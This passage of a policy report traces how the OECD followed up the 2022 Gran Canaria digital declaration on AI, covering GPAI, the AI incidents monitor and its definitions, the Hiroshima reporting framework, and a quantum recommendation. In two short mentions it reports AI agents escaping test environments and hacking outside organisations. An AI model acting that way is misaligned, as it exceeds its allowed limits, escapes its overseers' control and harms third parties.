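Observers at the time did not treat AI as the main news either. Buckridge called the Declaration "wide-ranging" and highlighted its support for the multi-stakeholder system of Internet governance. Villa Mateos listed cybersecurity, digital rights, data flows, the technology forum and digital infrastructure as the new initiatives for the coming year. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, welcomed the passages on connectivity, digital divides and the green transition. These choices partly reflect the interests of telecoms companies and Internet registries, but the call on AI was also easy to miss.

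### The Tokyo declaration

Three weeks before the Gran Canaria meeting, ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) met in Tokyo on 22 November 2022 and adopted a declaration entirely about AI. GPAI, which the OECD has hosted since the partnership's launch in June 2020, brings governments and experts together to work on AI projects. Twenty-four countries and the European Union took part in the Tokyo meeting, and the declaration was GPAI's first ministerial declaration, according to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

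The text, published by GPAI (2022), has 13 short points, nine of them about the partnership's own affairs. Ministers thank the outgoing chairs, welcome Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye as members, look forward to the projects planned for 2023 and welcome India's election as incoming chair. They do not ask anyone to develop governance frameworks or monitor incidents. The single call in the Gran Canaria Declaration is more informative about what governments or international bodies should do about AI.

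The Tokyo text is firmer in two places. Ministers reaffirm their commitment to the OECD AI Principles by name, and they "oppose unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI that conflicts with their shared values. The second statement is weaker than it sounds, because ministers give no examples and governments can be expected to oppose what is already unlawful.

Ministers in Tokyo also said more about funding than those in Gran Canaria, who asked the OECD for far more work without saying who would pay for it. The Tokyo ministers encouraged members to help pay for the partnership's secretariat and for a proposed pooled fund for its projects. They welcomed GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), approved that day, partly because these would help prepare for such funding.

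Some of these differences are to be expected, because GPAI was set up to run projects, whereas the OECD committee develops policy and standards. The Tokyo ministers drew the same distinction when they noted that the OECD had created a Working Party on AI Governance, which "complements GPAI's project-based approach". The Gran Canaria Declaration mentions neither the working party nor GPAI.

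## What the committee did next, 2023 to 2026

The clearest documentary link between Gran Canaria and the OECD's later work is a strategy paper that the Secretary-General sent to the Council on 12 April 2024. In *The OECD's contribution to policies to optimise the digital transformation*, the OECD (2024) lists its priorities for digital policy, "drawing on the call for action" in the Declaration. Two of the three AI requests in the OECD Declaration reappear there almost word for word, and the third reappears in a longer form:

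| Request | Declaration, December 2022 | Strategy paper, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | "support the development of forward-looking, coherent and implementable frameworks" | "Supporting the development of forward-looking, coherent and implementable frameworks" |
| Evidence | "provide evidence, foresight, tools and incident monitoring" | "Providing evidence, foresight, tools and incident monitoring" |
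| Guidance | "Provide guidance to help countries benefit from artificial intelligence" | "Providing further guidance to help countries benefit from AI" |

The longer version names the fields the guidance should cover, such as health, education, finance and tax administration. Unlike the ministers' call on AI, it also acknowledges earlier guidance by adding the word "further".

The paper also borrows from the Declaration on topics other than AI, such as semiconductor supply chains and online disinformation, so the drafters clearly worked from it. But the Declaration may not have changed their plans. The paper's reference number, C(2022)14/REV4, suggests a first version existed in 2022, probably well before the ministers met, and the AI priorities include items ministers had not asked for, such as expanding the AI Policy Observatory. The Secretary-General called 2023 "a pivotal year" because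 of the spread of generative AI, and warned that some of the proposed work would need additional resources.

The Council discussed the paper in February and March 2024, and the committee discussed it in early April. The April version ends with a draft conclusion for the Council to adopt, so it does not show whether the Council approved the paper.

By then the committee had its current name, the Digital Policy Committee. Documents numbered in 2023 still use the old initials, CDEP, so the name probably changed in late 2023 or early 2024.

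### Where the results came from

By December 2026 the OECD had produced something in response to every part of the call on AI. Much of it had other origins:

| Result | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| AI incidents monitor (2023) | Work begun before Gran Canaria |
| Definitions of AI incidents and hazards (2024) | Work begun before Gran Canaria |
| Common format for incident reports (2025) | Work begun before Gran Canaria |
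| New definition of an AI system (2023) | Generative AI |
| Revised AI Principles (2024) | A review required since 2019, with changes prompted by generative AI |
| Reporting framework for AI developers (2025) | The G7 |
| Merger with the Global Partnership on AI (2024) | A separate agreement between the two bodies |
| Due diligence guidance for AI (2026) | Work begun before Gran Canaria |
| Expert group on AI futures | Possibly Gran Canaria, possibly generative AI |
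| OECD.AI Index (2026) | The 2019 AI Recommendation |
| Global Forum on Technology (2023) | Gran Canaria |
| Recommendation on Quantum Technologies (2026) | Partly the Global Forum, so indirectly Gran Canaria |

### AI incidents

The incident work began before the workshops of summer 2022. An OECD stocktaking paper lists an industry dialogue in Singapore about an "OECD Global AI Incident Tracker" on 29 March 2022, almost nine months before ministers asked for incident monitoring. According to the OECD's report on definitions, the Secretariat gave the working party on AI governance a concept note on a common reporting framework and a monitor in November 2022. The note already contained a working definition of an AI incident.

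In January 2023, a month after the Declaration, the OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents. Ministers' support may have helped, but the group continued the work of an earlier expert group on classifying AI systems. Its co-chairs included officials from the European Commission, the American standards institute NIST and the White House science office, at a time when the European Union and the United States were working on AI rules or standards of their own.

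The group's definitions came out in May 2024, after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
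- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. The scale also includes serious AI hazards, serious AI incidents and, at the top, an "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

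These definitions are broad. Disinformation can count as an incident, and so can training a model on copyrighted material, even before anyone has used the model. The OECD aligned its definition of "serious AI incident" with the draft EU AI Act, but it let each government decide which incidents and hazards to address. This flexibility made agreement easier, but two countries could use the same definitions and still publish figures that are not comparable.

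The monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, and relies on news reports because companies do not disclose many incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the method in use since November 2024. A news intelligence service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately. An event's label changes from incident to hazard if most articles about it describe only a hazard. Another model writes a summary, adds details such as the country and type of harm, and looks for duplicates. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

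In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, but this total does not measure the harm AI has done. Entries for 4 and 5 December included warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn, each labelled a hazard. Two entries covered the same fall in the price of bitcoin. A romance scam in Taiwan was listed as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped it before the victim lost any money. Under the OECD's own definitions, it should have been listed as a hazard.

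A few entries from two days are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to read much into the total. The monitor is more useful for finding cases. The same two days' entries included the European Union's planned investigations of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data more carefully. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. These shares show what journalists write about, which may not match how often each kind of harm occurs.

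Better data would require reports from people with first-hand knowledge. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a standard format for such reports. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the monitor, the OECD's AI classification framework and the OECD's product recalls portal. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

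Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The names of the AI system and its developer are optional. This lets people report an incident when they do not know which product was involved, but a regulator looking for a dangerous product would need its name. National authorities can make more fields mandatory, but the format itself does not oblige anyone to report an incident.

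The OECD planned to test the format by letting the public submit incidents to the monitor, an option it was still developing in September 2025. In December 2026 it still labelled the monitor a beta version and described it as an automated monitor of the media. Ministers got incident monitoring within about a year of asking for it, but monitoring based on direct reports has taken much longer.

### Frameworks for governing AI

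The committee's most influential AI result after 2022 may be the revised definition of an "AI system" in the AI Recommendation, which the Council adopted on 8 November 2023. The new definition adds "content" to the list of outputs, so that it clearly covers generative AI. It also allows for implicit objectives and for systems that keep changing after deployment.

The stated reasons for revising the definition were technical accuracy and recent developments, especially generative AI. According to the implementation review that the OECD (2024) prepared for ministers, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the revised definition. Both are legally binding, unlike the Recommendation. Laws that define AI in the same way are more likely to apply to the same products, which is a modest form of the coherence between countries that BIAC and the AI panel had wanted in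 Gran Canaria.

The review was the five-year report that the original Recommendation required. The reviewers used a database of national AI policies, which governments update twice a year, and a questionnaire that went to the working party's delegates in December 2023. They found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

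These figures are good evidence of activity but weaker evidence that the AI Principles caused it, since many governments would have written AI strategies anyway. The link is more direct in Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye, which reported using the Principles as a basis for their strategies or governance frameworks. However, a country can endorse fairness in its strategy without its AI systems being fair.

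The reviewers concluded that the Recommendation was still "fit for purpose overall" but proposed updates on disinformation, misuse of AI systems, what developers and operators should disclose, how to address harmful behaviour by a system, and responsible conduct by businesses and their suppliers. The Council revised the Recommendation in May 2024. The review would have taken place without the Declaration, and the rise of generative AI explains many of the changes.

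Some of the questions sent to delegates came from a parallel G7 project, the Hiroshima process on generative AI. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the process in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency. It led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which these organisations explain how their practices compare with the code.

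Early participation was limited, and the OECD based its preliminary findings on reports from 20 organisations. It later introduced a simpler version, partly to help smaller companies. Organisations can submit a report at any time and are invited to update it every year, according to IT-Online. The new version also matches several risk management systems besides the Hiroshima code, which could spare companies some duplicate work. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI* give early results from this version. The latter covers how organisations govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

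The Hiroshima framework comes closest to what the AI panel in Gran Canaria had suggested, which was governance suited to general-purpose systems. Developers report on how they manage risk across their organisation, so nobody has to specify a single use for a system first. However, the G7 requested the framework, and reporting is voluntary.

In April 2024 the Secretary-General's strategy paper referred only to "coordination" with GPAI, the AI partnership the OECD already hosted. That July the OECD and GPAI agreed to combine their work on AI under the GPAI name. The committee had approved the incident definitions in March 2024, but as a result of the agreement, GPAI approved the reporting format that December.

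The merger gave some countries outside the OECD a larger role in the work. For example, officials from India, which had not taken part in the Gran Canaria meeting, contributed to the incident reporting format.

### Guidance, foresight and tools

At the Council's ministerial meeting on 3 and 4 June 2026, ministers noted new due diligence guidance for responsible AI, according to the OECD (2026). The Secretariat had described plans for such guidance in its 2022 background paper, so this project, too, was already planned when ministers met in Gran Canaria.

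Ministers also noted a pilot version of an AI Policy Toolkit and a report that matches measures of AI's capabilities to occupations. The toolkit helps officials map their country's AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from elsewhere. It is probably the most direct response to the request for guidance on how countries can benefit from AI.

Ministers had wanted this guidance to cover all sectors and involve other committees. In September 2023 the OECD started a series of AI papers open to all its departments, and by April 2024 it had published nine, on subjects including finance, employment and skills. The Declaration may have encouraged this, but interest in AI was growing in nearly every policy field by then. The German-backed programme on AI and work had also brought several OECD departments together since 2020.

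The Declaration's influence is most plausible in the foresight part of the call, because the background paper had no section on foresight. The OECD has since created an expert group on AI futures, but ChatGPT also gave it a strong reason to do so, and the timing is consistent with either explanation. The subject has become more pressing since then. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, from December 2026, starts from the recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments.

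Work on the tools requested in the Declaration mostly continued existing projects, such as the 2021 framework for comparing such tools. By April 2024 the OECD's online catalogue held nearly 600 tools and metrics for trustworthy AI.

In late September 2026 the OECD website still described the OECD.AI Index in the future tense, but by December the index was online and assessed countries' progress in implementing the AI Recommendation. The index clearly originates in the Recommendation itself, which called in 2019 for metrics and for evidence on implementation. Ministers in Gran Canaria had asked for something different, better measurement of AI research and use. The index may put more pressure on governments than the Declaration did, since few will want to compare badly with their neighbours.

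### The Global Forum on Technology

The Global Forum on Technology held its first event on 6 June 2023, on the schedule Knudsen had announced, with more than 300 participants. It began with three technologies, including quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing and communication.

A focus group of experts on quantum technologies followed. Barreneche, Benallaoua and Valenzuela (2025), in *An overview of national strategies and policies for quantum technologies*, thank its members for their help. At the June 2026 ministerial meeting, the Council welcomed a new Recommendation on Quantum Technologies. According to the OECD's *International co-operation for the second quantum revolution* (2026), the forum held a side event there, with support from Finland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom, at which countries discussed their strategies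 and the risks to security and privacy.

Business at OECD's *OECD landmark recommendation on quantum technologies* calls the Recommendation the first international standard in its field and credits the forum's analysis with helping to "lay the groundwork". The statement quotes Knudsen, who now co-chairs Business at OECD's digital committee. He presented the Declaration and promoted the forum in 2022, so he has some stake in its success. Still, the focus group's part in the OECD's earlier research supports the account.

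The best-documented case of the Gran Canaria meeting leading to a new OECD standard concerns quantum technologies, not AI. The Declaration explains only part of this result, because ministers asked for a place to discuss technology, not for a standard.

### The Internet principles and the next ministerial

Ministers also asked the OECD to review its Recommendation on Principles for Internet Policy Making, partly because of threats to an open and interconnected Internet. The review has no deadline, and it is unclear whether the committee has completed it. The strategy paper of April 2024 does not mention it, although the paper draws heavily on the Declaration. The OECD says that it regularly reviews its guidance on digital policy, but this is a general statement and does not refer to this review.

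The OECD does not appear to have called another digital ministerial by early December 2026. The gaps between the first four were ten, eight and six years, so a meeting in 2028 would fit the pattern. In 2024 the Secretary-General proposed a digital forum every year or two, possibly alongside the Council's annual ministerial meeting, if there was money for it. The Council's June 2026 meeting dealt with AI and quantum technologies. If the Council continues to cover such topics, the committee will have less need for its own ministerial.
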